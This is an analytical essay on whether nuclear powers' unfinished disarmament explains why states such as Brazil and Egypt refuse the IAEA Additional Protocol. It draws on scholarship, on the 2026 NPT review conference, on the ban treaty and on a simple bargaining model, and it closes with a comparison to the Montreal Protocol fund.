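Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia all negotiated easier terms with nuclear suppliers without having to wait for a nuclear power to disarm. Yet diplomats from many non-nuclear states say their governments would do more against the spread of nuclear weapons if the five nuclear-weapon states did more to give up their own. Specialists call this claim the linkage hypothesis.

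If unfinished disarmament is the real reason for refusing, the United States could win support for wider inspections by ratifying the nuclear test ban treaty or cutting its arsenal further. If it is not, there may still be good reasons to disarm, but persuading Brazil or Egypt to accept the Additional Protocol will take something else.

Unfinished disarmament can't by itself explain why some non-nuclear states refuse new obligations and others accept them, because all of them are looking at the same five arsenals. Brazil and South Africa have complained about those arsenals in the same joint statements, but South Africa accepted the protocol and Brazil did not. Disarmament could still matter if governments become more willing to accept new obligations when it advances, or if some governments care about it much more than others.

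### How disarmament might make a difference

Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, tried to identify every argument for and against the hypothesis, because commentators had long asserted opposite answers as if they were obvious. Knopf's 2013 summary for policymakers, *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress* (International Security), distinguishes direct from indirect linkage. In direct linkage, a nuclear power's conduct leads another state to seek the bomb. In indirect linkage, states that may have no interest in the bomb resent the nuclear powers' failure to disarm and stop helping to enforce the rules, which makes it easier for someone else to break them. Refusing the Additional Protocol would normally be a case of indirect linkage.

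Some critics see no link of either kind, and others expect a reverse linkage, in which disarmament makes proliferation worse. An article from the Arms Control Association counts 31 countries under the American "nuclear umbrella" that might otherwise be tempted to build their own weapons, and some might do so if the United States disarmed carelessly. Knopf takes this risk seriously, but his research on security guarantees found that allies tend to judge a guarantee by the quality of the relationship, the extent of defence cooperation and whether Washington consults them, rather than by the size of the American arsenal. Allies such as Japan and South Korea also already have protocols in force, so reverse linkage does little to explain which states refuse inspections.

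Knopf groups the possible causes of linkage under security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology. Security could produce a link where a state's main rival is one of the five nuclear powers. Indian elites, for example, often cite China's weapons as a reason India needed the bomb. A state that worries about a neighbour outside the five has less reason to care what the five do. Institutions matter because the NPT is a bargain, and governments that feel cheated can hold up new measures at conferences that work by consensus. Norms matter if other governments find nuclear weapons harder to condemn while the five treat them as essential. In domestic politics, a minister who wants to sign a protocol may have to answer opponents who point to the nuclear powers' broken promises. Psychology covers how individual leaders react to all this.

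Each of these can also work against a link, or have no effect. Knopf concludes that neither side's arguments apply everywhere, so some linkage probably exists, strong in some circumstances and weak in others. That is a sensible starting point, but it rests on what is plausible. The argument that governments are indifferent to disarmament may well fail in some countries, but that does not show that any government changed its policy because a nuclear power disarmed.

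Knopf argues that the strongest reason to expect a link is fairness, which combines norms and psychology. The nuclear powers are asking others to accept the Additional Protocol and limits on enrichment when they haven't finished their own part of the original exchange. People often react strongly to unequal treatment, even when reacting hurts them. In laboratory games, many turn down money rather than accept a very lopsided split. A government might similarly refuse to strengthen inspections even though it would be worse off if a neighbour built a bomb.

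A government may not behave like an offended individual. A diplomat may be sincerely angry about Article VI, but the decision on a protocol also involves a defence ministry, an atomic energy authority and often a legislature, which have their own concerns. Knopf expects progress on disarmament to have only a modest effect, because many other factors influence what governments decide about nuclear weapons and how well the nonproliferation system works.

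### What sixteen foreign ministries said

In 2008 many American policymakers hoped for a new bargain, in which the United States would take further steps towards disarmament and non-nuclear states would support further measures against proliferation. Deepti Choubey of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, put the idea to officials from sixteen foreign ministries. They represented American allies inside and outside NATO, leading countries of the Global South and members of the Non-Aligned Movement. *Are New Nuclear Bargains Attainable?* (Choubey 2008) reported that the officials thought such a bargain was unfair and based on a misreading of the political situation.

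They objected that the nuclear powers already owed them disarmament and should not offer it in exchange for new obligations. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Choubey said at the launch of the study that the nuclear-weapon states would have to fulfil their earlier commitments before others would consider more obligations. The Brazilian diplomat Achilles Zaluar named some of those commitments. He wanted the United States to ratify the test ban treaty and to give disarmament and peaceful nuclear energy the same attention as nonproliferation. He also wanted the parties to fulfil the thirteen "practical steps" towards disarmament that they had agreed in 2000.

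These answers fit Knopf's fairness argument better than ordinary bargaining. A government that withholds its signature to get a better deal wants the other side to know what it would accept in return. The officials Choubey interviewed objected to being offered a deal at all. But a tough negotiator might say the same thing, since treating disarmament as something already owed lets a government demand it without promising anything in return. The officials said they would "consider" new obligations afterwards, which left them free to refuse.

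There are other reasons why officials' own accounts are weak evidence of motive. The sixteen countries were ones Choubey thought important, so they may not be typical of the more than 180 non-nuclear parties. Foreign ministries also speak for only part of a government. Choubey urged non-nuclear states, especially NATO members, to resolve inconsistencies between their foreign and defence ministries. A Brazilian diplomat who sincerely wants disarmament may be unable to overrule the navy.

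Disarmament is also a more respectable reason to give than commercial advantage. Carnegie Endowment's *A 2007 Report Card* (2007) lists Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and South Africa as countries that did not want to be shut out of a growing enrichment market. It describes other states as resentful because they had gained little from nuclear cooperation and because the nuclear powers had not kept the disarmament bargain. An official from a country with a commercial interest in enrichment could mention only the disarmament complaint and still be telling the truth.

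The interviews are more reliable as a guide to which arguments will fail in a negotiation. American officials who presented long-promised disarmament as a new concession could expect hostility, whatever its real cause.

### Ford's objection

Christopher Ford, a former nonproliferation official in the George W. Bush administration, rejected the hypothesis, which he called the "credibility thesis". He identified two assumptions behind it in *Nuclear Disarmament, Nonproliferation, and the "Credibility Thesis"* (Ford, 2009). The first is that the nuclear powers, above all the United States, lack credibility on disarmament. The second is that if they gained it, many more governments would help deal with proliferators such as Iran and North Korea. Ford doubted both assumptions and complained that people rarely mentioned the other four nuclear-weapon states.

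One of Ford's objections in *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?* (2010) was that, if disarmament won cooperation, some of that cooperation should already have appeared. The American and Russian arsenals had fallen steeply over the previous two decades, but the problem of proliferation had on the whole become worse.

This is good evidence against a simple version of direct linkage, in which fewer American warheads would make Iran or North Korea less interested in having their own, but few supporters of disarmament believe that version. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes a reply by the foreign policy writer David Shorr, who knew of nobody who expected "a spontaneous change of heart" in Tehran or Pyongyang. Shorr expected American cuts to shift attention from the United States to the states seeking weapons, and to help Washington persuade third countries to put pressure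 on them. North Korea's continued programme does not refute this claim, which has to be tested by looking at what third countries did.

### The test of 2009 and 2010

President Barack Obama gave supporters of the hypothesis something close to an experiment. In Prague on 5 April 2009 he committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons, and his administration pursued new cuts with Russia and ratification of the test ban. Choubey (2009) asked more than 35 officials and experts from eighteen countries what had changed, and wrote in *Restoring the NPT* that the review conference of May 2010 could be a key marker of whether Obama's approach was making non-nuclear states more cooperative.

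The officials agreed that the mood was better. A Brazilian official said that in 2009 delegates preparing for the conference had agreed on an agenda "in no time", whereas in 2005 it had taken three weeks. An Indonesian diplomat said that the change in Washington had altered the attitude of key members of the Non-Aligned Movement. But an Egyptian diplomat saw little difference "on the ground", and said that the conference could not succeed without progress on the Middle East. An Australian diplomat said that success would include universal acceptance of the Additional Protocol, as well as American priorities such as the test ban.

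The 2010 conference agreed on a final document, which the 2005 conference had failed to do, but the protocol remained voluntary. Ford noted that the document hardly went beyond what the parties had agreed on nonproliferation in 2000, and that it avoided the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme. Because the United States had made concessions on disarmament and Israel to get the document, he considered it another case of the United States acting on the credibility thesis, not proof that the thesis was right.

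Ford also examined two other supposed successes of the period. At a summit on nuclear security in April 2010, governments promised to secure their own nuclear material better but pledged no serious joint effort and avoided the question of new production. The United States had obtained tougher sanctions on Iran, but Ford attributed these to Iran's own behaviour, especially the discovery of a secret enrichment plant near Qom and Iran's rejection of a fuel deal in October 2009. He doubted that talk of abolishing nuclear weapons had influenced Russia or China, since neither seemed to want abolition.

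The Security Council's vote on those sanctions is one of the few direct tests of whether third countries became more helpful. In June 2010, two months after the United States and Russia signed New START, Brazil and Turkey voted against the sanctions. No member had voted against the previous round in March 2008. The vote shows that the new American policy wasn't enough to win Brazil and Turkey over on a question they cared about. It doesn't show that they were unmoved by Obama's speech, because both had just negotiated a fuel exchange with Iran and did not want sanctions to wreck it.

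How much the episode proves depends on how much the United States disarmed, and Ford's own account suggests it disarmed rather little. He described the New START cuts as minor, going only slightly below the bottom of the range in the 2002 treaty that Bush had signed. The Senate had not ratified the test ban. The administration was modernising its weapons infrastructure, had kept nuclear weapons in Europe, and had refused both to promise never to use them first and to set a timetable for disarmament. Ford listed these points partly to show that American policy had remained prudent. They also weaken his test, because a government that judged the United States by its actions would have seen little disarmament to reward.

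The timing adds to the doubt, because Ford spoke eighteen months after the Prague speech and governments often take longer than that to bring a protocol into force, even when they want one. The episode is decent evidence that encouraging words and a modest treaty don't produce new commitments on inspections, but we can't infer from it what a much larger change would have done.

### Can anyone test intent?

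Ford expected supporters of the hypothesis to answer that the nuclear powers hadn't done enough. He called this answer unfalsifiable, because as long as any weapons remain, someone can blame continuing problems on them. He also said he had heard Sergio Duarte of Brazil and Abdul Minty of South Africa argue that American reductions had brought no benefits because the United States had made them for the wrong reasons.

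Knopf gives a more sympathetic account of the same position. He writes that non-nuclear states judge compliance with Article VI less by the number of warheads than by policies that suggest a nuclear power means to keep its weapons indefinitely. This is a reasonable way to judge a promise to negotiate "in good faith", because good faith is about intention. A government that retires surplus warheads while paying for replacements designed to last for decades has made real cuts but given little sign that it plans to disarm.

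Outsiders can test a claim about intent if the people making it say in advance which actions would count and what they would do in response. The thirteen steps of 2000, which all the NPT's parties agreed to and Zaluar cited eight years later, partly meet the first requirement. Some can no longer be carried out as written, because the parties called for preserving a treaty limiting missile defences, which the United States left in 2002. But the United States could still ratify the test ban, and Knopf considers ratification an especially strong signal.

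The reply fails the second requirement. Neither Zaluar's comments nor Brazil's 2008 strategy contained a promise to sign the protocol after a particular step. Knopf says, fairly, that American officials can't dictate to other countries what counts as a sign of commitment. But that leaves the judgement to the countries that would have to accept more inspections if they found the evidence sufficient.

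Ford's charge therefore fits the demand in the loose form that governments usually give it, but not every possible version. If Brazil promised to begin parliamentary approval of a protocol within two years of the United States ratifying the test ban, anyone could check whether the promise was sincere. Brazil has not made such an offer, and the Senate has never given it an occasion to by approving the test ban.

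### No reward for progress, a penalty for its absence

Scheinman, the Obama administration's envoy on nonproliferation from 2014 to 2017, reads the evidence much as Ford does, although he might have been expected to defend the administration's approach. He found no direct evidence that advances or setbacks in arms control had changed which states sought nuclear weapons, or had produced the political support needed to strengthen the system.

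The 1990s provide the strongest support for the linkage hypothesis, but Scheinman shows that even this evidence is ambiguous. While the United States and Russia were making deep cuts in their nuclear arsenals, the parties to the NPT extended it indefinitely, the IAEA adopted the model Additional Protocol, and suppliers tightened their export rules. South Africa dismantled its weapons, Brazil and Argentina abandoned their presumed weapons programmes, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan returned the Soviet weapons on their territory. But in the same period Iran and North Korea accelerated their secret programmes, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network sold nuclear technology on the black market, and India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998.

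Most of the successes also have other explanations. The end of the Cold War made it easier for the two largest nuclear powers to disarm and for other states to feel secure. Brazil and Argentina changed their nuclear policies after moving from military to civilian rule, and the IAEA wanted the protocol because inspectors had missed Iraq's programme. Scheinman adds that there are few cases to learn from. Nine states have nuclear weapons, the same number as thirty years earlier, though North Korea has replaced South Africa. He thinks security explains the known cases better than disarmament does.

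He did find that non-nuclear states withhold support for nonproliferation measures as leverage to obtain disarmament commitments. As a result, he says, proposals such as making the protocol a standard for verification or nuclear trade have remained "on the shelf" after years of debate.

It is odd for a lack of disarmament to reduce cooperation if more disarmament doesn't increase it. Both findings could hold if some governments won't cooperate without disarmament but also have other reasons to refuse. Brazil, for instance, would still have a submarine programme to protect. Governments may also cite disarmament because the argument is always available, and would find another if they lost it. Or the nuclear powers may have done too little for anyone to see the benefit. Evidence from periods of modest progress can't separate these explanations, because we would expect continued refusal under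 all three.

The 2026 review conference offers some evidence against a strong link between progress on disarmament and non-nuclear states' support for the treaty. If the link were strong, the expiry of New START three months earlier should have weakened that support. European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* reports that a large majority of non-nuclear states were still prepared to adopt a final document in which negotiators had largely watered down their concerns, notably on disarmament. States disagreed over several sections, but Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that a very important reason the conference failed to adopt the document was a sentence about Iran, which the United States insisted on and Iran refused to accept.

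Most non-nuclear states thus continued to back the NPT even as disarmament went backwards. That counts against the warning, common before review conferences, that the system will collapse unless the nuclear powers disarm. It is weaker evidence about whether these states would accept new obligations, because a government can value the NPT highly and still think it has accepted enough obligations already.

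### What the statistical studies measure

Each side can choose the case histories that support its view, so a study of many countries would help. Political scientists came to the subject late. In their introduction to a collection of research on nuclear postures, Gartzke and Kroenig noted that few scholars had examined how the policies of states or international institutions encourage or slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

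In *Signing Away the Bomb*, the political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow studies why states join the NPT and obey it. *Membership* (Kaplow 2022) tests two explanations for joining against data on which states had joined the treaty over time. Kaplow finds that states were more likely to join when the system looked effective, judged by how many countries already belonged, how strong the inspections were, how well others enforced the rules and how far members had cooperated in the past. The usual explanation, pressure from the United States, has trouble explaining how membership changed. Case studies of Australia and Switzerland illustrate why effectiveness matters, since a state hesitates to give up the nuclear option unless it expects others to do the same.

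Kaplow (2022), in *Compliance*, applies the same idea to states that have already joined the NPT, using data on members' weapons programmes and a case study of Japan. Members become more likely to comply after several years with few violations, and more likely to cheat when they see widespread cheating.

Kaplow's results support part of the fairness argument, since they suggest that governments watch whether others keep their commitments. But a non-nuclear state may watch its neighbours much more closely than it watches the five nuclear powers. Kaplow doesn't list disarmament among the signs of effectiveness, although a government could count it as part of the history of cooperation. His findings also suggest that stronger inspections attract members, although stricter rules are commonly thought to drive some away. Neither chapter tests which governments accept the Additional Protocol. If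 the same reasoning applied, a government should have become more willing to sign it as other countries did. That may describe Indonesia or Morocco, but it plainly doesn't describe Brazil.

Onderco and Vignoli (2025), in *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, examined how treaty design and countries' security situations related to the time states took to ratify disarmament treaties between 1976 and 2020. States took longer to ratify treaties that imposed heavier obligations, and ratified sooner when the terms were precise and the treaty delegated more authority to an outside body. States in a rivalry with another state also took longer. Alliance membership may have sped up ratification, but the statistical evidence for this was weak.

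The rivalry result fits Egypt well. The results on treaty design give mixed predictions for the Additional Protocol, which is demanding but also precise and relies on the IAEA to carry it out. The study can't settle the matter because each protocol is an agreement between the IAEA and one state (or a group such as Euratom's members), not a multilateral treaty open to all. The nuclear powers' record on disarmament also wasn't one of the two factors tested in the study.

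A better study of the protocol would use the date each state brought it into force. It would compare states with and without enrichment plants, rivals, American pressure and significant nuclear activity. The effect of disarmament would be hard to measure, because every country sees the same amount of it in any given year. Researchers would need to test whether states that care a lot about disarmament respond to it more than states that care little.

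Governments' speeches could supply that missing measure. In *Is the NPT unraveling?*, Barnum and Lo (2020) analysed statements at review conferences for signs that nuclear and non-nuclear states were growing apart. They used Wordfish, a program that places speakers on a single scale by comparing how often they use particular words. *Multidimensional conflicts over disarmament and international security*, a study of speeches in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, points out that such work covers a narrow subject at particular moments. The committee meets every year, so its debates could fill the gaps between review conferences.

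Even then, speeches would show only a government's public position. A program that counts words might rate Indonesia and Egypt as similar, although only Indonesia has accepted the protocol.

The raw adoption figures are a cruder test. States continued to bring protocols into force after 2012, while the United States and Russia abandoned one arms control treaty and let another expire. Adoption was slower than before 2012, as the linkage hypothesis would predict, but it would have slowed anyway because fewer states were left to adopt a protocol.

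### What each explanation predicts

Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, sorts the research into five camps, which emphasise national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits tied to a treaty, and domestic politics. He concludes that scholars can't yet decide between them and that several causes often operate together. For the narrower question of who refuses the protocol, the competing explanations do make different predictions:

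| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament decides | Holdouts sign when the nuclear powers advance, and other states stop signing when they retreat | Failed after New START in 2010, and other states continued to sign as arms control declined |
| Unfair treatment | Governments reject new bargains until the nuclear powers keep old promises, then relent | The first part held in Choubey's interviews, the second is untested |
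| Leverage over disarmament | Holdouts name a price and sign once they receive it | Brazil has named no precise price |
| A regional rival | States with a rival outside the rules refuse | Held for Egypt, but not for Brazil |
| Technology to protect | States with enrichment plants or naval programmes refuse | Held for Brazil, but Japan enriches uranium and accepted |
| Others' compliance | States accept as more countries do so | Held for many states, but not for the main holdouts |

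None of these explanations accounts for every holdout. Unfinished disarmament explains the least about why some states sign and others refuse, because both groups share that grievance. Regional rivalry and sensitive technology explain more, but each applies to only some countries.

Unfinished disarmament better explains why so many governments, including some that have adopted the protocol themselves, oppose making it compulsory. They give up little by opposing this, and a sense of unfairness could be enough to sustain their position. If the nuclear powers made serious progress on Article VI, those governments would probably be the first to change their position.

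## What has withholding gained, and when does it make sense?

Non-nuclear states have obtained many disarmament pledges at review conferences. The nuclear powers have carried out few of them, and by 2026 they were reluctant even to repeat them.

### What became of the pledges

In 2000 the five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. This was one of the thirteen practical steps, which also included bringing the test ban into force and negotiating a treaty to end the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons. In 2010 the parties adopted an action plan with 64 items, 22 of them on disarmament. The five promised to speed up progress and report on it in 2014, but they set no numbers or dates for cutting warheads.

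*The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf 2026) describes what has happened since. The test ban still lacks nine of the ratifications it requires, including those of China, Egypt, the United States, and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. The talks on material for weapons have been stuck for decades in the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva. The moratorium on testing has done better, as none of the five has openly tested a weapon since the 1990s. But the United States accuses China of a secret test in 2020, and President Trump has threatened to resume American testing.

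The United States and Russia, which own about 90 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons, agreed on one more round of limits in New START. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* (2026) reports that Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year, but Washington did not reciprocate, and American officials argued that a treaty with Russia alone no longer suited the strategic situation. Two days after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

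In a friendlier signal, Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Agreeing on that need does not commit them to giving up any warheads.

Reductions in the global nuclear stockpile had stalled long before New START expired. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, dates the stall to the past decade. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, report that China has added about a hundred warheads a year since 2023.

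Rauf, who used to head the IAEA's office for verification and security policy, says the pledges made in 2000 are legal commitments. This is debatable, because a conference's final document is not a treaty and no parliament ratified it. But the five nuclear-weapon states agreed to the text, and other governments are entitled to hold them to it.

### How the 2026 conference failed

The two previous review conferences had each broken down over one regional dispute. In 2015 the United States blocked the final document because of a proposal for a conference on the Middle East zone, and in 2022 Russia objected to the passages on Ukraine. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, describes the 2026 conference as also breaking down over a regional dispute, this time about Iran.

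The conference opened in New York on 27 April. The United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 and again from February 2026, although those facilities were under IAEA safeguards. On the first day, the American delegation objected at length when the Non-Aligned Movement nominated Iran for one of the conference's largely ceremonial vice-presidencies.

The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a draft document unusually early to leave time for negotiation. He then cut it from thirteen pages to eight, removing whatever delegations could not agree on. To satisfy Russia, he dropped paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and on safety at the Zaporizhzhia plant, which upset Japan, South Korea and several European governments. He also removed a paragraph on nuclear sharing, the practice of stationing American nuclear weapons in allied countries.

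The five nuclear powers quarrelled over one another's arsenals for four weeks, but Arms Control Today reports that they worked together to strip specific commitments from the section on disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first and last drafts. The first described disarmament as urgent, criticised the expansion of arsenals, mentioned a successor to New START, and stated that extending the NPT indefinitely did not entitle anyone to possess nuclear weapons indefinitely. The last draft omitted all of this, and the parties would only have called on the five to hold a "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms control talks.

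Observers disagree about how much of the old pledges remained. Kimball (2026) writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that the document would have reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010. Rauf, who compared the last two drafts paragraph by paragraph, found that the parties would only have "recalled" them. Sethi and Samudra also found that the 2000 undertaking was only recalled, with a qualifying phrase attached. If Rauf, Sethi and Samudra are right, non-nuclear states were struggling to get the five to repeat a promise the five had made in 2000.

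Non-nuclear states did win one argument. The United States wanted to delete the passage supporting the test ban, but a large majority insisted on keeping it. The last draft still said that the nuclear-weapon states needed to ratify the ban.

Around midnight, as the final day began, Viet issued a text that delegates took to be nearly final. According to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), only one paragraph was in brackets, which usually means that delegations have not agreed on it. It expressed concern about unresolved breaches of safeguards agreements and ended with the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and complained that Viet had cut an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities.

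Viet could have put the draft to the conference and made one of them block it in public. When the delegates returned at about five in the afternoon, he told them he would not, because he could see there was no agreement. He said later that he had wanted to stay neutral. The United States then proposed separately adopting the paragraphs on improving future reviews. Japan supported the idea, but Russia and China opposed it, and the conference ended with no agreement on substance.

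The dispute over Iran did more to prevent an agreement than disarmament linkage did. Non-nuclear states disliked the disarmament section, but most did not make their consent depend on a better one. After the conference, the New Agenda Coalition criticised the nuclear powers as inflexible and said that many non-nuclear states had shown "considerable flexibility".

Rauf argues that Iran was only the immediate cause of the failure, and that the nuclear-armed states and their allies had already stripped the document of substance. He is right about the draft. Because it was so weak, few of the governments that normally support the NPT had much reason to fight for it, and Elbahtimy noticed widespread indifference among them. But the parties would probably still have adopted it if Iran and the United States had agreed on a sentence.

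An older case also suggests that a review conference can succeed without disarmament. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that the parties reached consensus in 1985, when nuclear arsenals were close to their Cold War peak. The United States and the Soviet Union had decided to cooperate at the conference despite their rivalry. The 2015 conference failed even though their arsenals were far smaller by then.

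### Did refusal produce any disarmament?

Non-nuclear states have obtained promises when the nuclear powers needed something from them. In 1995 the United States wanted to extend the NPT without a vote, and Egypt got a resolution on the Middle East in return for agreeing. Refusing the Additional Protocol has not given anyone comparable leverage over nuclear arsenals. There is no good evidence that a nuclear power has scrapped a weapon or ratified a treaty to persuade Brazil, Egypt or any other holdout to sign it.

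The timing also counts against it, because the steepest American and Russian cuts began as the Cold War ended, several years before the protocol existed. Withholding could more plausibly have influenced New START, which the two presidents signed less than a month before the 2010 review conference. The Obama administration badly wanted the conference to succeed, and it may have encouraged the two presidents to finish the treaty on time. But the previous treaty had expired in December 2009, so they already had a strong reason to replace it, and no holdout had offered to accept the protocol in exchange.

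The American government wants other countries to accept the protocol, but it probably would not concede much in return. It stopped demanding that Saudi Arabia accept the protocol in order to help American companies sell reactors, so it is unlikely to give up part of its arsenal to persuade other countries to accept it.

Withholding might still have had effects that are hard to see. Officials may have taken other countries' resentment into account without writing it down, and pressure may have stopped things from getting worse. The fight over the test-ban passage in 2026 could have made it a little harder for the United States to resume testing. Chatham House seems about right in expecting that steady pressure from a united group of non-nuclear states would make obstruction more politically damaging but would not by itself transform the behaviour of the five nuclear-weapon states.

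After the conference Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's top disarmament official, gave the nuclear powers a stronger warning. She said it was "simply wrong" for them to assume that other states would keep their nonproliferation obligations if the nuclear powers neglected their own obligations to disarm. She may turn out to be right, but so far that assumption has done the nuclear powers little harm. As Wan notes, no state has left the NPT since North Korea in 2003.

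Refusal has worked better for smaller aims. States that objected to the Additional Protocol kept it voluntary, and Brazil and Argentina got suppliers to accept ABACC as an alternative to it. In both cases the other side gave up little, and the states seeking the concession had a vote or a veto in the deciding body.

### The ban treaty

In 2017 many non-nuclear states tried a different approach and wrote a disarmament treaty of their own. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its parties to have, test, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. No nuclear power took part in the negotiations, but 122 states voted to adopt the treaty, and it came into force in 2021.

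Joining the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is nearly the opposite of withholding, because the parties accept a further obligation without waiting for the nuclear powers to disarm. The obligation is light for most of them, since they had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. They must keep at least the inspections they previously accepted, but they do not have to adopt the Additional Protocol. Brazil could therefore sign the treaty on the day it opened for signature, in September 2017, without changing its position on the protocol.

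By November 2026, 101 countries, just over half of the world's states, had signed or joined the TPNW, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026). All 54 African states support it in some form. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and 33 of Europe's 47 states oppose the treaty, mostly because they rely on American nuclear protection or have their own weapons. Argentina, which shares Brazil's position on the protocol, also opposes it. The treaty has gained parties more slowly than the main treaties on weapons of mass destruction did at the same age, although its pace in recent years has been similar to the early NPT's.

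The ban treaty's review conference, held from 30 November to 4 December 2026, contrasted with the NPT's. The parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports. They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. In the declaration they rejected the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

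States can reach consensus more easily when those that would have to disarm are absent. But even a sympathetic speaker, Libby Flatoff, told the delegates that the treaty "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states" (Arms Control Association, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit*, 2026). She urged its members to concentrate on a few concrete demands, such as a freeze on the size of nuclear forces and new talks between the United States and Russia.

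The ban treaty's members have made a rule that they control and no single government can block. They may also have made nuclear weapons less respectable, which could matter over several decades. Neither they nor the states that withhold have yet found a way to make the nuclear powers disarm. But the treaty's members have at least not had to refuse inspections while trying.

### A simple model of the choice

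Refusing can be sensible even when it probably won't succeed. The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose powerful states ask a government to accept a new obligation and promise it something in return. The government can accept now and hope they deliver, or withhold acceptance until they do.

Let g be the security the government gains from the obligation, c the cost of the obligation, b the value of the promised benefit, and s the penalty for refusing, such as lost trade or suspicion. The chance that the benefit arrives is p1 if the government accepts now and p2 if it withholds. Its expected results are:

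Accepting now: g − c + p1·b

Withholding: −s + p2·(b + g − c)

A government that accepts the obligation now is certain to get the security and bear the burden that come with it, but it may never see the promised benefit. One that withholds is certain to face the penalty for doing so. If the benefit arrives, it then accepts the obligation, with the same security and burden.

Take g = 1, s = 1 and p1 = 0.2, so a government that accepts now has a one-in-five chance of receiving the benefit.

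| Cost (c) | Benefit (b) | Chance if withholding (p2) | Accepting now | Withholding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | Withhold |
| 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | Accept |
| 4 | 10 | 0.2 | −1 | 0.4 | Withhold |
| 4 | 100 | 0.2 | 17 | 18.4 | Withhold |

When the obligation costs 2, the decision depends on how much refusing raises the chance of delivery. If withholding raises it from 20 to 25 per cent, withholding is the better choice. If it makes no difference, the government incurs a penalty without making delivery more likely, and should accept. Withholding becomes the better choice at about 22 per cent, so a little influence is enough when the benefit is this large.

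When the obligation costs 4, the government does better by refusing even though refusal has no influence at all. Raising the benefit from 10 to 100 doesn't help, because withholding stays ahead by 1.4. To see why, subtract one result from the other. Withholding is better when this sum is above zero:

(p2 − p1)·b + (1 − p2)·(c − g) − s

The benefit, b, affects the choice only in proportion to the difference between p2 and p1. If the two chances are equal, b drops out, and the government compares the penalty with the cost it avoids by not accepting the new obligation. With b = 10, it would still do slightly better by withholding if that cut the chance of delivery from 20 per cent to 1 per cent.

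A government in this position can complain sincerely about the broken promise, and the promise may well be broken. But the grievance is a pretext in the sense that it doesn't drive the decision. Offering a bigger reward that is just as doubtful won't change the government's mind. To do that in the example, the other side would have to bring the cost below 2.25 or raise the penalty above 2.4.

Brazil's veto in the Nuclear Suppliers Group greatly improved its chance of getting what it wanted, but its refusal to accept the protocol seems to have had almost no effect on disarmament. It still refuses, as we would expect from the model if the protocol is a heavy burden on its navy and centrifuge plants. For Indonesia the burden was small, so accepting was the natural choice.

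Most states are too small for their refusal to matter, but a large group refusing together might have some influence. Each member would then be tempted to accept the obligation, avoid the penalty and leave the others to hold out. This could partly explain why so many members of the Non-Aligned Movement have accepted the protocol.

In the model, a government that has withheld accepts the obligation once the benefit arrives. This assumption is doubtful, because in every row of the table the obligation's burden outweighs the security it brings. After receiving the benefit, the government would be better off finding another reason to refuse, unless someone could take the benefit back or punish the government further. Disarmament is especially hard to exchange this way, because a nuclear power can't disarm for Brazil alone. The nuclear powers therefore have their own reason to distrust the exchange.

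The model also treats a government as one decision-maker facing a single choice. In practice, its ministries may disagree, and a reputation for holding out may help it in later negotiations. The model gives no weight to fairness and leaves out partial delivery, which is common in disarmament.

Finally, p1 and p2 are guesses, because the decision to deliver belongs to the nuclear powers, and a non-nuclear government can only partly see their reasons. The government also never learns what would have happened if it had chosen differently, so officials who believe that holding out will eventually work can go on believing it for a long time.

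## Where else have poorer states made obligations wait for benefits?

Developing countries have also held out for money, medicine and technology, which are easier to exchange for a signature than disarmament is. Donors can provide these in instalments, and outsiders can often count them. An AI agreement would probably offer something similar. Countries that held out for a fund to protect the ozone layer got one within about two years. In talks on biological weapons, governments that tied inspections to technical cooperation have gained little from doing so in a quarter of a century.

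### A fund for the ozone layer

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer and were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries could delay compliance for ten years, but China and India stayed out anyway. Both expected many more of their people to buy refrigerators, and companies in rich countries controlled most of the substitutes for CFCs.

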